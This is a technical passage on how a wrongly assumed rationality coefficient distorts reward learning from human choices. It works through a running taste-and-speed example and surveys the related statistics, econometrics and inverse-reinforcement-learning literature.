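In 100 comparisons, Ana picks the less tasty dish about 15 times and the slower dish about 19 times. Each mistake adds the weight on that attribute to the total shortfall, which is 22.3 under her true weights. The total is 18.9 if speed gets all the weight and only 14.8 if taste does, since mistakes about speed then add nothing. As β̂ grows, the estimate therefore tends to 0°, and Ana's real but weaker preference for fast service disappears from it. For large β̂ the speed weight is roughly 0.5/β̂, as it would be under a free scale. The taste weight would also shrink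 under a free scale, but here it has to stay near one.

The result also depends on which questions the learner asks. Suppose that 60% of the comparisons are about taste and 40% about speed. In a hundred comparisons, Ana now makes about 18 mistakes about taste and 15 about speed, so giving speed all the weight produces the smallest shortfall. The weight shifts heavily toward speed even without an extreme coefficient. At β̂ = 5, going from an even split to 60:40 moves the best-fitting angle from 7.7° to about 76°, where the learned reward treats a point of speed as worth four points of taste. With the correct coefficient, the angle is 30° for either split.

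Operations researchers use the same criterion in inverse optimisation, which infers the objective behind observed decisions. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) calls it the absolute sub-optimality loss and says that estimates of this type are often easy to compute but lack statistical properties. According to *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (2015), noise can mean that no set of parameters makes every observed decision optimal. An inconsistent estimator, which does not approach the truth as data accumulate, may then predict poorly however much data it has. *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions* (2017) shows that two existing inverse optimisation estimators are inconsistent when people choose suboptimally.

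### Very small assumed coefficients

When β̂ is close to zero, all options have nearly the same probability, and the log-probability is almost a straight line in the reward:

ln P(c) ≈ −ln n + β̂ × (r(c) − average reward on the menu).

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of attributes, and we choose the weights that maximise the chosen option's reward minus the average reward of the available options, summed over all choices. If the weight vector has a fixed length, the best weights point in the direction of the average difference between the attributes of what the person chose and those of what was available. Statisticians call this a linear estimator because it can be computed by adding up attribute differences.

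For Ana, the chosen dish has on average 0.204 more points of taste and 0.122 more points of speed than the rejected one, which gives an estimated angle of 31°. This is close to the true angle because a noisy person's choice probabilities are nearly proportional to the reward gaps. Ana favours the better dish by a margin of 41 percentage points for taste and 24 for speed, a ratio of 1.67, compared with 1.73 for the true weights. For a careful person with β* = 5, the margins are 97 and 85 points. These margins are closer to equal, so the linear estimator gives 41°.

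The linear estimator's accuracy for Ana also depends on the even split between questions. If 80% of the comparisons are about taste, the average differences become 0.326 and 0.049, and the angle falls to 8.5°. The estimator gives taste more weight because it came up more often, even though Ana cares about it no more than before. A learner with the correct β̂ avoids this error because it compares her choices on each question with the percentage it predicted for that question.

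### When the direction survives anyway

If the scale is fixed, a wrong β̂ means assuming a choice curve with the wrong steepness. Econometricians and statisticians have studied a more general version of this problem since the 1980s. They assume that the probability of a choice depends on a weighted sum of attributes through some unknown curve, and ask when fitting the wrong curve still recovers the direction of the weights. The curve is called the link function, although strictly that name belongs to its inverse.

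Paul Ruud gave a set of sufficient conditions in 1983. In 1989, Li and Duan, in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, extended the result to a large class of estimators, including maximum likelihood. They require the loss to be convex in the weighted sum, its expected value to have a proper minimum, and the attributes to satisfy a symmetry condition. Let X be the attribute differences in a comparison, and V the true weighted sum of those differences. Chang, Park and Yan (2025), in *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, write the condition as

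E(X | V) = aV + b,

where a and b are constant vectors. If we collect all the comparisons with the same true reward gap and average their attribute differences, that average must change along a straight line as the gap grows. The condition holds if X has an elliptical distribution, such as a normal distribution, whose contours of equal density are ellipses.

For any candidate weights, we can replace the score they give each comparison with the average of their scores for all comparisons with the same true gap. This can't increase the expected loss, because the loss is convex and the choices depend only on the true gap. Under the symmetry condition, the averaged score is a multiple of the true gap, plus a constant. So for any candidate weights, some multiple of the true weights fits at least as well.

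This leaves open whether the best multiple is positive. Chang and colleagues point out that Ruud assumed without proof that a suitable maximum exists, and that the multiple could in principle have been zero or negative, which would mean finding no preference or a reversed one. They prove that it is positive under essentially his conditions, if the noise also has a median of zero and at least one attribute varies continuously.

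Ana's comparisons violate the symmetry condition. Which dish comes first in a pair is arbitrary, so we can count each pair in both orders, which makes the possible gaps ±0.866 and ±0.5. The dishes differ by (1, 0) whenever the gap is 0.866 and by (0, 1) whenever it is 0.5. Reversing a pair flips the signs of both the gap and the difference, so b has to be zero, and the average difference would have to equal the gap times the same vector a in both cases. This is impossible because no multiple of (1, 0) equals (0, 1). Chang and colleagues mention that giving some observations more weight than others can sometimes meet the condition, but it wouldn't help here because each size of gap comes from only one kind of comparison.

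These theorems let the learner choose the length of the weight vector, which a fixed scale doesn't. For weight vectors of length one, a stronger symmetry is sufficient, in which the attribute differences are spherically distributed, meaning equally likely in every direction. The log-likelihood combines β̂ times the reward of the chosen option with a normalising term that depends on the options offered but not on the person's choice. Under spherical symmetry, the average normalising term is the same for every weight vector of length one, so the average log-likelihood differs between candidates only through the reward of the chosen options. On average, the true direction maximises this reward, and multiplying it by β̂ doesn't change where the maximum lies.

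An elliptical distribution isn't enough to recover the direction of the true weights, w, if the estimate is constrained to ordinary unit length. *Estimation of the Directions for Unknown Parameters in Semiparametric Models* (2023) proves that for elliptical attributes centred on zero, the linear estimator points along Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the attributes vary and how they vary together. The estimate therefore exaggerates attributes that vary a lot, as happened when 80% of the questions were about taste.

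*Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression* (Plan and Vershynin, 2012) avoids this problem when reconstructing a signal from yes-or-no measurements. If the measurements are normally distributed but correlated, it limits the length of Σ^½w instead of the length of w. For rewards, this limits how much the inferred reward gap varies across the comparisons. The same correction brings the linear estimate in the 80:20 example back from 8.5° to 31°, even though the attributes there are not normally distributed.

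Under Plan and Vershynin's assumptions, their estimator doesn't require knowing the coefficient or the shape of the choice curve. It recovers the direction even if random errors flip nearly half of the answers, though it then needs many more answers. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) describes the remaining condition as a minimum signal strength, which any strictly increasing choice curve satisfies. A very small β̂ therefore need not harm the inferred direction if the comparisons are normally distributed and the learner uses the right measure of length.

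It may still waste data. For independent standard normal attributes, Hsu and Mazumdar show how many comparisons the best possible estimator needs to locate d weights to within an error of ε, up to logarithmic factors:

| True coefficient β* | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| below about 1 | d/(β*²ε²) |
| between about 1 and 1/ε | d/(β*ε²) |
| above about 1/ε | d/ε |

The linear estimator does as well as any other method in the noisy range, but its guarantee stops improving once β* exceeds 1. For a person with β* = 10, it may therefore need about ten times as many comparisons as the best method.

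Requiring comparisons to have a spherical or normal distribution is a strong assumption. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, quotes Ruud's admission that his assumption is "too restrictive to be generally applicable". Cramer also fits a logistic model to simulated data whose noise is not logistic. The estimated weights fall from 1 to about 0.96 with normal noise and 0.84 with noise that takes only two values, but they remain nearly equal to each other. This is weak evidence that the ratio of weights is preserved in general, because the two attributes had normal distributions and identical true weights. They were interchangeable, so the ratio had little room to change.

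Without the symmetry, statisticians can still bound the error. *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) derives a bound on the bias of least squares when the average differences don't follow a straight line. *One-bit compressed sensing with non-Gaussian measurements* (Ai, Lapanowski and colleagues, 2012) bounds the error when attributes vary independently but aren't normal. This second bound shrinks as the largest weight does, because a sum of many small independent contributions is close to normal even if each contribution isn't. That doesn't help when there are only two attributes and one has a weight of 0.866.

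Ai and colleagues also show that people who never make mistakes can fail to reveal the direction of their weights. Suppose the two options in every comparison differ by exactly +1 or −1 on each attribute. A person with weights (1, ½) and one with weights (1, −½) then answer every question the same way, because the first attribute always decides, even though they disagree about whether the second attribute is good or bad. If they sometimes made mistakes, the frequency of those mistakes would reveal the difference, but when the reward scale is fixed, the learner can interpret that frequency correctly only if it has the right coefficient.

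It is easier to learn only whether each attribute is good or bad. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, proves that estimates from a wrong choice model usually don't approach the true weights, but that their signs are correct under conditions that are easy to satisfy. In one of his simulations, the true weights were −2 and 1, and the fitted model left out a random influence on people's choices. With two options and 1,000 people, the best-fitting weights were −1.17 and 0.67, so the signs were right but the ratio of the weights' sizes fell from 2 to about 1.75. In Ana's case, the speed weight also remains positive at every finite β̂, but ranking a tasty dish against a fast one requires the ratio of the weights.

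A designer who wants weights of length one can also impose the length after the fit. *Score estimation in the monotone single index model* (2017) describes a least-squares estimator that does this by fitting the weights without restricting their length and then dividing them by their length. If a learner with β̂ = 5 does the same with Ana's comparisons, it first finds weights of 0.17 and 0.10, then divides by their length to get 0.87 and 0.50. These weights have an angle of 30°, whereas imposing the length during the fit gives 7.7°.

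### What a prior does

A Bayesian learner can have a free scale and still favour rewards of a certain size. Suppose its prior for each of Ana's weights is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so it expects taste and speed to matter equally, at 45°. The questions are again evenly split, and Ana's choices match her long-run percentages exactly. The most probable weights after seeing the data then point in these directions:

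| Comparisons per attribute | β̂ = 0.2 | β̂ = 1 | β̂ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41° | 36° | 31° |
| 100 | 34° | 31° | 30° |
| 1,000 | 31° | 30° | 30° |

With little data, the assumed coefficient affects the inferred direction even though the scale is free. A learner with β̂ = 0.2 treats each choice as weak evidence, so it stays close to the prior for longer. The evidence about a weight grows in proportion to the number of comparisons times β̂². Matching the strength of this prior takes roughly a hundred comparisons per attribute at β̂ = 0.2, but only one at β̂ = 5. Overestimation looks good in the table only because the prior is wrong about the direction and Ana's choices happen to match her true percentages. With ten real choices, chance can easily make the fast dish look better than the tasty one, and at β̂ = 5 the prior would do little to correct the error.

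A prior centred on zero, whose equivalent machine-learning programs often use as a penalty on large weights, has a different effect. While the penalty keeps the weights small, the log-likelihood is nearly a straight line, and the learner behaves like the linear estimator. This barely affects Ana's angle when the questions are split evenly between taste and speed, and it stays between 30° and 31°. But with 16 comparisons about taste and 4 about speed, β̂ = 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, the learner arrives at 9.5°.

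In all these cases the prior's influence fades, because each new choice adds to the log-likelihood while the prior stays the same. A narrower prior takes more comparisons to overcome, about a hundred times as many if its standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 1. As long as the prior doesn't exclude any size of reward, the learner eventually reaches the rescaled copy of the true weights, which has the correct direction.

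A fixed scale is equivalent to a prior that gives zero probability to every other scale, so no amount of data can correct it. More data can even make the estimate worse. If a learner with β̂ = 5 and weights of length one starts with a prior that favours the correct 30°, its estimate will gradually move towards 7.7° as it sees more of Ana's choices.

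## How does a wrong coefficient change the learner's confidence, and which error is worse?

A learner can identify Ana's favourite dish and still be far too sure of it, or not nearly sure enough. Consider again the Bayesian learner with two equally plausible candidates, one with noodles better by 1 and the other with soup better by 1. A noodle lunch is e^β̂ times as probable under the first candidate as under the second, and the reverse holds for a soup lunch. The log posterior odds, which are the logarithm of the ratio between the two posterior probabilities, are therefore

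β̂ × (noodle lunches − soup lunches).

Suppose β* = 1 and Ana eats noodles twice and soup once:

| Assumed coefficient β̂ | Probability that noodles are better | Lead in lunches needed for 99% | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 23 | 0.65 |
| 1 (correct) | 73% | 5 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 | 1.35 |

All three learners rate noodles as the more likely favourite. If half of all people prefer each dish and everyone has β* = 1, the dish that someone eats twice out of three times is their real favourite in 73% of cases, which is the probability that the learner with the correct coefficient gives. The learner with β̂ = 5 puts its chance of being wrong at about 1 in 150, but it is wrong in about one case in four. In this example, the reported log odds are always β̂/β* times the correct log odds.

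The last column gives the log loss for both errors. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the right answer, so lower is better. A learner that ignored Ana's lunches and said 50% would score 0.69. Underestimating β wastes some of the evidence, but the loss stays below 0.69. Overestimating β can push the loss above 0.69. With this 2–1 split, that happens once β̂ exceeds about 2.2, and the loss then grows without limit as β̂ increases.

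These differences in confidence exist because the two candidates fix the reward scale. If the scale is completely free, a wrong coefficient changes neither the ranking of the dishes nor the learner's confidence about which is better. Suppose the learner allows a reward gap of any size and starts with a flat prior over gaps. Changing β̂ then stretches or shrinks the posterior over gaps but leaves the probability on each side of zero unchanged. After two noodle lunches and one soup lunch, the probability that noodles are better is exactly 75% for any β̂.

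### Tempered likelihoods

Statisticians who distrust their model sometimes weaken the evidence by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. Each observation then counts as a fraction η of an observation. The resulting distribution is a tempered posterior, one form of generalised Bayesian inference. In the two-candidate example, halving β̂ is exactly the same as tempering with η = ½, since both halve the log odds.

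In general they differ. Tempering the Boltzmann rule with coefficient β gives

exp(ηβ r(c)) / [Σ exp(β r(c′))]^η,

while replacing β with ηβ gives

exp(ηβ r(c)) / Σ exp(ηβ r(c′)).

Tempering the likelihood and lowering β̂ can give the same numerators but different normalising terms. Tempering multiplies the whole log-likelihood by η, so it flattens the peak without moving it. Lowering β̂ on a fixed scale both flattens and moves the peak. If Ana is careful, with β* = 5 and weights at 30°, the likelihood still peaks at 30° for a learner that uses the correct coefficient and tempers with η = 0.2, but at 41° for one that assumes β̂ = 1.

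The distinction matters for methods that lower β in order to discount suspect answers. Horter and colleagues do this when training a reward model. A language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias affected each answer, and a logistic function turns the estimate into a coefficient between 0 and 1, lower for more suspect answers. They describe the effect as downweighting. How hard a comparison pushes the reward model towards the chosen answer depends on the gap in its favour that the model has already learned:

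push = β × (1 − σ(β × gap)).

When the model's reward gap in favor of an answer is zero, an answer with β = 0.2 has a fifth as much influence as one with β = 1. At a gap of 3 it has more influence, 0.071 against 0.047, because a low β requires a much larger gap before the choice looks nearly certain. Tempering with η = 0.2 would reduce the influence to 0.009. The reversal occurs only when the gap in favor of the answer exceeds about 2.5. When the model's rewards strongly favor the other option, lowering β does weaken a suspect answer's influence as intended.

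### Credible sets

A 95% credible set is a range of rewards that together have 95% of the posterior probability. If the behavioural model is right and there is plenty of data, the set usually also contains the true reward in about 95% of repeated experiments. This guarantee disappears with a wrong model, for two reasons. First, the posterior concentrates around the best-fitting reward, which may not be the true one. Second, the posterior's width depends only on the curvature of the log-likelihood, whereas the estimate's actual variation between samples also depends on how variable the choices are. These two measures of spread are only guaranteed to match when the model is right.

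We can work out both effects for the learner that infers weights of length one from Ana's taste and speed comparisons. Her true angle is 30° and β* = 1. Suppose it has a flat prior over angles and sees 100 comparisons of each kind that match her long-run percentages. The standard large-sample approximation gives:

| Assumed coefficient β̂ | Estimated angle | Standard deviation the learner reports | Actual standard deviation of the estimate |
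|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31° | 26° | 12° |
| 1 (correct) | 30° | 12° | 12° |
| 5 | 7.7° | 2.8° | 3.4° |

At β̂ = 5, the 95% credible set runs from about 2° to 13°, far from the true 30°. The set is a little too narrow, but the main problem is that it is centred on the wrong angle. Tempering could widen it but wouldn't move its centre. At β̂ = 0.2, the set is more than twice as wide as necessary, and the true angle is well inside it. Its centre is also off by about 1°, but this error would become detectable only after more than a quarter of a million comparisons of each kind.

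A learner that underestimates β* can start out underconfident and still end up confident in the wrong answer. When Ana is careful (β* = 5) and the learner assumes β̂ = 1, it estimates 41° instead of the true 30°. After 100 comparisons of each kind, it reports a standard deviation of 7°, so its 95% set still includes 30°. From about 170 of each kind onwards, the set excludes 30°.

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) tested this kind of calibration directly. Its method estimates how bad a learner's policy might be by drawing many reward functions from the posterior and calculating how much the policy would lose under each one. It then reports an upper bound that, with high confidence, covers the loss for at least 95% of the posterior. The absolute values of the reward weights must add up to one, which fixes their scale.

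The test used 200 random mazes of 9 by 9 squares with eight kinds of terrain. The demonstrator took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. When the learner assumed a coefficient of 50, the reported bound was often below the true loss. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave highly accurate bounds that were still tighter than a worst-case bound that ignores the likelihood. Lower values made the bounds looser. According to Brown and Niekum, earlier work used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations. They used 100 for flawless demonstrations, and the bounds were accurate in that case.

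This is good evidence that overestimation makes a learner overconfident on a fixed scale. It doesn't show how large an overestimate is needed, because a demonstrator who errs at a constant rate doesn't follow the Boltzmann rule and so has no true β*. A coefficient of 50 is an especially poor match for such a demonstrator. Under the rule, if one action is worth only 0.1 less than another, the odds of choosing it are about 1 to 150, so the learner treats even a small mistake as strong evidence about the reward.

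### The gridworld experiments

The best-known comparison of the two errors comes from Ghosal and colleagues. They simulated people moving around 10-by-10 grids of tiles in four colours, where reaching the goal in the bottom-right corner ended the episode. Movement was slightly unreliable, with transition noise of 0.1. Each colour had a reward for landing on it, and the four rewards formed a vector of length one. The learner computed an exact posterior over 1,000 such vectors.

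The simulated people followed the Boltzmann rule at a range of true coefficients and gave demonstrations, comparisons or stop commands, one type at a time. The learner received answers to five randomly chosen questions. It then averaged the reward vectors, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and found the best policy for this posterior mean. Ghosal and colleagues measured the damage as normalised regret,

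1 − (learned policy's true reward − random policy's) / (best policy's true reward − random policy's).

This is 0 for a perfect policy and 1 for one no better than random movement.

The experiment compared three learners. One always assumed β̂ = 1, one used the true coefficient, and one used a fitted coefficient. The fitted coefficient came from telling the simulated person to pursue four known reward functions, asking five questions about each, and choosing the coefficient that made the answers most probable. The mean fitting error was about 0.05 for all three feedback types.

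When people were very noisy, so that β̂ = 1 was an overestimate, the default learner had much higher regret than the other two. The fitted learner did about as well as the one with the true coefficient. When people were more careful than the default assumed, the choice of coefficient made little difference to regret. This held for all three feedback types. Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't estimate β accurately to err on the side of underestimating it.

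Ghosal and colleagues also measured the squared distance between the inferred and true reward vectors. Overestimation increased both this distance and regret, but underestimation also increased the distance. They suggest that adding a constant to a reward function can move the vector a long way without changing behaviour. That is doubtful here because episodes could end early at the goal, so adding the same amount to every colour makes a longer walk more attractive and can change the best route.

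A simpler explanation is that the posterior mean shrinks. A low β̂ leaves the posterior spread over vectors of length one that point in many different directions, and their average is a short vector. Optimising a short vector produces the same policy as optimising a long one with the same direction, so the shrinkage affects squared error but not regret.

Ana's two attributes show the effect with five answers, as in the experiment. Her true weights are again at 30° with β* = 1. Suppose she picks the tastier dish in two of three comparisons about taste, and the faster one in both comparisons about speed. These answers happen to make speed look more important to her than it is. With a flat prior over all directions, the posterior means are:

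| Assumed coefficient β̂ | Direction | Length | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63° | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| 1 (correct) | 65° | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 77° | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The learner with β̂ = 0.2 has almost the same direction as the correct learner, so it would rank nearly all dishes the same way, but it has the largest squared error. The direction of the learner with β̂ = 5 is further from the true one because it treats Ana's one choice of the less tasty dish as strong evidence that taste hardly matters to her. If β̂ grew without limit, the direction would approach 90°, where taste doesn't matter at all.

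When β̂ is low and the prior over directions is flat, the posterior mean points the same way as the linear estimator, and β̂ affects only its length. As β̂ approaches zero, the learner's squared error approaches 1, the same error as inferring no preferences at all. A learner confident in the direction opposite the true one would have a squared error of 4.

### Is the asymmetry real?

The experiments kept the default β̂ at 1 and changed β*, so moving from overestimation to underestimation also meant moving from noisy people to careful ones. Five answers from a very noisy person contain much less information than five from a careful person, and regret would be high for the noisy person even with the right coefficient. Comparing the default learner's regret at the two ends of the β* range therefore mixes the harm from a wrong β̂ with the harm from poor data.

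The fair measure is the gap between the default learner and the one with the true coefficient, since both see equally noisy people. The asymmetry remains on this measure, with a large gap when β̂ was too high and a small one when it was too low. But β̂ was too low when the person was careful, and a careful person's answers may be good enough for almost any learner to find a decent policy, which leaves little room for underestimation to do harm. So the main experiment doesn't establish that, for the same person, a β̂ ten times too low is safer than one ten times too high. Testing that would require fixing β* and varying β̂. Ghosal and colleagues did vary the assumed value in an appendix, but with shortsighted demonstrators who don't follow the Boltzmann rule.

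Five questions are also too few to show the slower harm from underestimation. For careful Ana, the shift from 30° to 41° is small compared with the uncertainty that remains after five answers. The paper mentions similar results in a driving simulator, but that test used biased feedback, so the evidence about people who follow the Boltzmann rule comes from the gridworlds.

### What the three propositions prove

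Ghosal and colleagues support their advice with three short propositions. All contain something true, but each claims more than its proof establishes.

The first is the claim that the true reward is a maximum likelihood estimate at any β̂ if the person never errs. The estimate of 45° for flawless Ana contradicts this. The proof maximises exp(β̂ r(c)) for the chosen option c but leaves out the sum in the denominator, which also depends on the reward. A single comparison shows that the true reward need not maximise the likelihood. If two dishes differ by one point of taste and Ana picks the tastier one, a learner with β̂ = 1 gives this choice a probability of 70.4% under her true weights, but 73.1% under weights that count only taste.

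If the person picks the best of n options, the true reward gives that choice a probability of at least 1/n at any β̂, because no other option has a larger exponential term. A flawless person's choices are therefore never very improbable under their own reward function, even if another reward function fits better.

The second proposition is that the learner becomes more confident as β̂ increases. Confidence means low Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. The proof compares the two extremes of β̂. At β̂ = 0 the data have no effect, so a uniform prior stays uniform. As β̂ goes to infinity after a single choice, the probability of every reward function under which that choice wasn't the best goes to zero. This doesn't prove that confidence rises steadily in between, and it doesn't always. Suppose the two candidate reward functions agree that noodles are better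 but put the gap at 1 and 3, and Ana eats noodles once. At β̂ = 0 each candidate has a probability of 50%. At β̂ = 1 the candidate with the larger gap has 57%. At very high β̂ both candidates predict noodles with near certainty, so the probabilities return to about 50% each.

With an uneven prior, confidence can fall at first as β̂ rises. Suppose the learner initially gives 90% probability to soup being better by 1, and Ana eats noodles once. At β̂ = 1 the probability of soup being better drops to 77%, and at about β̂ = 2.2 the two dishes are equally likely to be better. Above that value, the learner becomes increasingly confident in noodles. The result in the limit still holds, and confidence still grows steadily in special cases such as the one at the start of this section, where the candidates are exact opposites, the prior is even and one dish is ahead.

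The third proposition concerns mistakes. If the person picks an option that falls short of the best one by some amount under the true reward, then

P(choice | true reward, β̂) ≤ exp(−β̂ × shortfall).

This inequality is correct. Ghosal and colleagues describe it as an exponential decrease in the likelihood, but the likelihood can rise while its upper limit falls. If noodles, soup and salad are worth 2, 1.9 and 0 and Ana picks soup, the likelihood is 33% at β̂ = 0 and 44% at β̂ = 1. It starts to fall only at about β̂ = 1.5, because at first a higher coefficient mostly takes probability from the salad.

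More importantly, the bound applies to the likelihood of the true reward, not to its posterior probability, which also depends on how well the other candidates explain the data. Suppose Ana, in the earlier example with two noodle lunches and one soup lunch, really does prefer noodles. Moving from β̂ = 1 to β̂ = 5 makes her choices about 22 times less probable under the true reward. Their probability falls by a much larger factor under the other candidate, so the posterior probability of the true reward rises from 73% to 99.3%.

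The limit in the second proposition explains the danger better. If a person makes one mistaken choice and some candidate reward makes that choice optimal, the posterior probability of the true reward goes to zero as β̂ grows. With many choices, the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest total shortfall, which is how Ana's interest in fast service disappeared from the learned reward.

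### Other tests of sensitivity

Bajgar and colleagues varied both the expert's true coefficient and the one the learner assumed. They tested every combination of four values, which produced gridworld behaviour ranging from random to optimal, using 30 random seeds and 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when its assumed coefficient was deliberately set too low. With more demonstrations, underestimating mattered less, but a slight underestimate still seemed better than an overestimate.

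The result agrees with the gridworld experiments of Ghosal and colleagues, but the measure was different. Bajgar and colleagues compared the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator gave to the truly optimal action. This tests how well the learner imitates the demonstrator, which it could do with the wrong reward. In the paper's standard gridworlds, the rewards also came from the same normal distribution that the learner used as its prior. With a correct prior and exact inference, no wrong coefficient can beat the true one on average under a measure that scores accurate probabilities highest. If the sensitivity test used the same set-up, the benefit of deliberate underestimation probably came from the approximations in the learning method or from the measure.

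Other studies bear on the question less directly. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, start a learner with demonstrations and then ask it to refine its estimate through comparisons. They set the coefficient for demonstrations by hand, usually at 0.02, and never varied it systematically. But their formula for the belief after the demonstrations is

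prior × exp(β × weights · sum of the demonstrations' features),

with no normalising sum. Three similar demonstrations therefore have the same effect as one demonstration with three times the coefficient.

In a simulated robot-arm task, three demonstrations led to slower learning than one, but faster learning than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the task's poor demonstrations, which concentrated the learner's belief further from the true weights. In the moon-landing game, three demonstrations were better than one, and in a driving task they helped only during the first ten or so comparisons. The robot-arm result is consistent with overconfidence in poor data slowing later learning, but three demonstrations also contain different information from one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the coefficient's effect.

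A wrong noise setting can look harmless when researchers measure only whether the learner's first guess is right. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) infer which of several goals a simulated agent is pursuing. Their agents make errors while planning rather than when choosing each action, so the noise setting isn't β, but it plays a similar role. In a task where agents stack blocks to spell words, they tested every combination of true and assumed noise levels, using 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 for each. Three quarters of the way through the agent's actions, the goal rated most probable was the true one in 80% to 90% of cases for all nine combinations. Accuracy averaged 85% when the two levels matched and 86% when they didn't.

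In the two-candidate example, too, β̂ never changes the favourite, only its probability. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues provide an unusually clear case of the two coming apart in one of their baselines, a Bayesian learner that uses the Boltzmann rule with a coefficient of 1. In a task about detecting computer intruders, it had to choose among 20 goals after watching agents that acted optimally:

| Part of the agent's actions seen | Cases with the true goal ranked first | Average probability of the true goal |
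|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 100% | 10% |
| One half | 100% | 25% |
| Three quarters | 100% | 55% |

Since the agents made no mistakes, any finite coefficient was an underestimate. The learner's ranking was perfect from the first quarter onwards, but it remained very unsure. If its log odds grew in proportion to the coefficient, as in Ana's case, and the other 19 goals were equally likely, a value of 5 would have raised the first probability from 10% to about 69%. The paper uses 5 when it compares this baseline with human judgements in another task, because the resulting probabilities were closer to people's. A test of only the learner's top guess would give no reason to prefer one value to the other.

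Underestimation can be the worse error when the size of the inferred reward matters. In an appendix on their electricity scheme, Landolt and colleagues consider what happens if they don't know a household's coefficient. The grid operator first infers the household's costs as if the coefficient were 1. It then adds known payments to some of the options, estimates β̂ from the answers, and divides the inferred costs by it. The error in a cost difference, as a fraction of its true size, is then

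|β̂ − β*| / β̂.

If β* = 1, an estimate of 5 makes every cost look a fifth of its true size, an error of 80%, while an estimate of 0.2 makes every cost look five times its true size, an error of 400%. Overestimating β* can't produce an error above 100%, but the error from underestimating it has no limit. To bound that error, Landolt and colleagues assume that the estimate is off by at most half of β*, so β̂ can't fall below half of β*.

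## What happens when sources of different reliability share one coefficient?

Landolt and colleagues give each household its own coefficient, but most learners use one for all their data, even when the data come from several people or types of feedback. If some sources are more reliable than others, a learner that can freely rescale the reward may still get the ranking wrong, because each source would need a different amount of rescaling, as with Ana's rushed and calm lunch breaks.

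Suppose a point of taste and a point of speed are each worth 1 to Ana. She answers questions about taste at home, where she takes her time and has a coefficient of 5. She answers questions about speed while she stands in the queue, where her coefficient is 1. The learner doesn't know this and assumes β̂ = 1 for everything:

| Questions about | True weight | Ana's coefficient | Better dish chosen | Inferred weight |
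|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 1 | 5 | 99.3% | 5 |
| Speed | 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 1 |

The learner mistakes careful answers for strong preferences, so it infers that a point of taste is worth five points of speed. It would choose a dish with one more point of taste over one with three more points of speed, though Ana would much prefer the faster dish. A different β̂ would multiply both inferred weights by the same number and leave the ratio at 5 to 1. More data would only increase the learner's confidence in that ratio.

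If only source k covers an attribute, and the learner assigns that source the coefficient β̂ₖ, the inferred weight is

(βₖ/β̂ₖ) × true weight.

The ranking is correct if βₖ/β̂ₖ is the same for every source. A learner that assumed coefficients of 10 and 2 for Ana would halve both weights and still rank all dishes correctly. With a free scale and plenty of data, the learner therefore needs to know only the sources' relative reliability.

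Equal weights with coefficients of 5 and 1 predict exactly the same choices as weights of 5 and 1 with a shared coefficient of 1. The learner therefore fits Ana's answers perfectly, and nothing in them reveals its mistake. To detect it, the learner would have to ask her some of the speed questions at home. She would then pick the faster dish 99.3% of the time instead of 73.1%, and the log-odds would be five times as large.

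### When both sources answer the same questions

The damage is milder if careful and noisy answers are spread evenly over the questions. Suppose half of the answers to every question come from a careful source with β = 5 and half from a noisy one with β = 1. The learner can't tell them apart and again assumes β̂ = 1. It sees only the average of the two percentages:

| True gap | Careful source | Noisy source | Average | Inferred gap |
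|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.1% | 55.0% | 64.0% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 99.3% | 73.1% | 86.2% | 1.83 |
| 5 | 100% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 5.70 |

A larger true gap always produces a larger inferred gap, because both sources pick the better option more often as the gap grows, but the two gaps don't grow in proportion. The learner roughly triples very small gaps, because the two sources' coefficients, 5 and 1, average 3. When the gap is large, nearly all the mistakes come from the noisy source, so the average error rate is about half of that source's own, and the inferred gap exceeds the true one by only about 0.7.

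These distortions can still reverse a choice between dishes. If a point of taste is worth 1 to Ana and a point of speed is worth 0.2, she would give up a point of taste only for more than five points of speed. A learner that asks about one attribute at a time infers weights of 1.83 and 0.58, so it would give up a point of taste for anything above about 3.2 points of speed. It would therefore accept four points, which Ana would refuse.

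The learner can also rank whole dishes in the wrong order if it compares them only indirectly. Suppose noodles are worth 2, curry 1.9, soup 0.95 and salad 0. The learner asks about noodles against salad, curry against soup, and soup against salad. It infers that noodles beat salad by 2.76, curry beats soup by 1.78, and soup beats salad by 1.78. The last two results put curry 3.57 above salad, so the learner ranks curry above noodles, although both sources prefer noodles. This couldn't happen if every pair came up equally often, because the fitted rewards would then rank the dishes by how often they win.

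Many real datasets fall between the two extremes. If taste and speed both have a true weight of 1, but 80% of the answers about taste are careful and only 20% of the answers about speed are, the learner infers weights of 2.8 for taste and 1.3 for speed. The ratio is then about 2.2 to 1 instead of 5 to 1.

### Surveys and sales data

Economists have long faced this problem when they combine surveys, in which people choose between hypothetical products, with sales data, in which people spend their own money on real ones. They fit the same choice rule to both and call the coefficient the scale parameter. In *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, Swait and Louviere (1993) warned marketing researchers that two datasets with unequal noise will produce weights of different sizes even if consumers' tastes are identical. They proposed allowing for a difference in scale first, then testing whether tastes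 differ as well.

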